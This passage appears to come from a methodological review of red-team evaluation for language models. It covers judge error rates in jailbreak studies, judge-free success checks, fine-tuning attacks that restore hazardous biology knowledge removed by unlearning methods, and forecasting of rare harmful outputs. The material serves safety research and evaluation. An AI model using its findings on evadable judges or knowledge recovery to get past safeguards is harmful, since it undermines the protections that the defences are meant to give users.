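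How much judges disagree also depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when measured by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by a model following written criteria. One likely reason is that matching English refusal phrases can't detect a refusal in another language. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

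To measure a judge's error rates, people have to label both responses it flagged and responses it didn't. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* aren't enough for this because they cover only responses that a judge had already flagged. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This is enough to expose a judge that performs badly, but often too few to correct for its errors accurately. If a judge wrongly flags five of 100 harmless responses, its true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

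That uncertainty matters most for resisting targets. Suppose the measured ASR is 5.85% and the judge's TPR is 90%. An FPR of 5% gives a corrected rate of 1%, an FPR of 2% gives about 4%, and an FPR of 8% gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The tester would do better to read every flagged response, which is only about 59 out of 1,000. This removes the false successes but doesn't recover the real ones the judge missed.

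The formula also assumes one response per request. A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries, so the tester can either correct the single-try rate or measure how often the final verdict is wrong after all the tries.

### Use checks that need no judge

Testers can sometimes choose a goal that leaves clear evidence of success. For example, Shen and colleagues gave their chatbots fake secrets, so a program can check any account number a chatbot reveals against the list of secrets it was given. A judge model might accept a number the chatbot made up as readily as one from the list.

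Testers on their platform can also specify in advance what text would prove that an attack succeeded. If that text appears, the platform counts a success without using the judge and records the match so that other people can check the verdict.

Even when the evidence is clear, evaluators need to define success carefully. In one 30-round test on the platform, the score added up to only 27 because in some rounds the attacker missed its goal but the target leaked something else. Shen and colleagues now count these leaks separately. The leaks are real failures of the target, but they don't show that the attacker could achieve its goal.

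For AI agents, a program can check whether the agent deleted a file or sent money. The program also has to check the details, such as whether a payment in Uchibeke's contest went to a recipient the rules allowed.

Researchers can also use questions with known answers. Lou and colleagues used a small model only to extract the final answer from each response, and a fixed program confirmed what it had extracted.

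These checks are easy to repeat, but they cover a limited range of harms. A simple text match would miss a secret that the target had paraphrased or encoded. Testers still need a judge for open-ended harms such as propaganda, because a planted string cannot show whether a text is persuasive.

### Tamper with the model to look for unseen weaknesses

The strongest prompt attack a tester finds shows only the least that attackers can achieve, because someone may later find a stronger one. Che and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from engineering, where builders test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use. For AI models, the equivalent is model tampering, which directly changes a model's weights or internal activity.

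They trained Llama 3 8B to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology, using eight different methods. They saved eight stages of each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 targets. They then used five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks to try to recover the knowledge, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. These are the results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

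| Method of removing knowledge | Accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, had almost erased the knowledge, but tampering brought back most of it. TAR resisted both prompts and tampering, but the model's writing was often not fluent.

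On 64 of the 65 targets, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also tried a private attack that only the co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute could use, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 targets. This second comparison is a better test of unseen attacks because the other researchers couldn't have designed the study around the private attack.

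Tampering attacks also modestly improved predictions of how vulnerable a target would be to prompt attacks. When the predictions were based on the results of four prompt attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual success of the strongest prompt attack was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

The 64 out of 65 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the targets came from one small model, and many were stages of the same training run. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on the nine-model panel. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. Success at recovering answers to one set of biology questions was also a poor predictor of performance on a different biology test.

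Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of the worst case. The estimate can be far too high, and it isn't a guaranteed limit. Against the representation rerouting defense, the best prompt attack reached 28%, while tampering reached 66%. The 66% figure is more relevant to open-weight models than to models whose weights are private.

Tampering can be quick. A single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. But tampering requires access to the weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. Governments increasingly build evaluations into their rules for AI, but Che and colleagues argue that current evaluation frameworks rely heavily on prompt attacks, which can miss the worst failures. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which measures how harmful a model becomes and how much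 ability it keeps.

### Forecast failures that are too rare to observe

A resisting target may never fail during a test but still fail in real use, where it receives far more requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from how close the target comes to failing. For each request, they measure the probability p that the target gives the harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They convert it to a score:

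ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ often falls along a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one request in n should exceed is:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

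| Most dangerous request in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using a helpful-only model's requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

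These forecasts assume that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models.

They explain that the line may curve, or that the test set may lack a rare, especially dangerous kind of request. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model fail, a million test prompts will probably not include one, but ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred. Likewise, testers can't use a set of plain requests to predict what a new style of jailbreak will do.

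Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. But they designed the game themselves, and the improvement on toxic messages was much smaller.

Forecasting more tries at the same requests is a separate problem. Feng and colleagues extrapolate from n tries to N with this formula:

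share still unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n / N)^s

The exponent s is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries, about 24% will still be unbroken after 1,000 tries when s is 0.4, and about 48% when s is 0.1. The tester has to estimate s again for each combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to make such forecasts, which uses more of the tries on the requests that are hardest to break.

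Both kinds of forecast also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mislabeled the few apparent successes against a resisting target, the forecast will extrapolate those mistakes.

### What to report

Readers can check a study's precautions only if the testers record them. Shen and colleagues' platform didn't record which model served as the judge, so their paper can't name it. A useful report would include the following:

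| | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the study offers an existence proof, a comparison or an estimate of robustness; the kinds of request it covers |
| Targets | Exact model version, system prompt, filters and software settings; baseline compliance; results on harmless tasks and requests; any training on similar attacks |
| Attackers | Which targets they developed the attacks on; what they knew about the defence; whether they could adapt to the final target |
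| Budgets | Tries per request, for attacks and for plain requests; whether attacks stopped at the first success; success per try and per request, with confidence intervals |
| Judge | Model and instructions; what counts as success; error rates for each target and attack; how many responses people checked and how they chose them |
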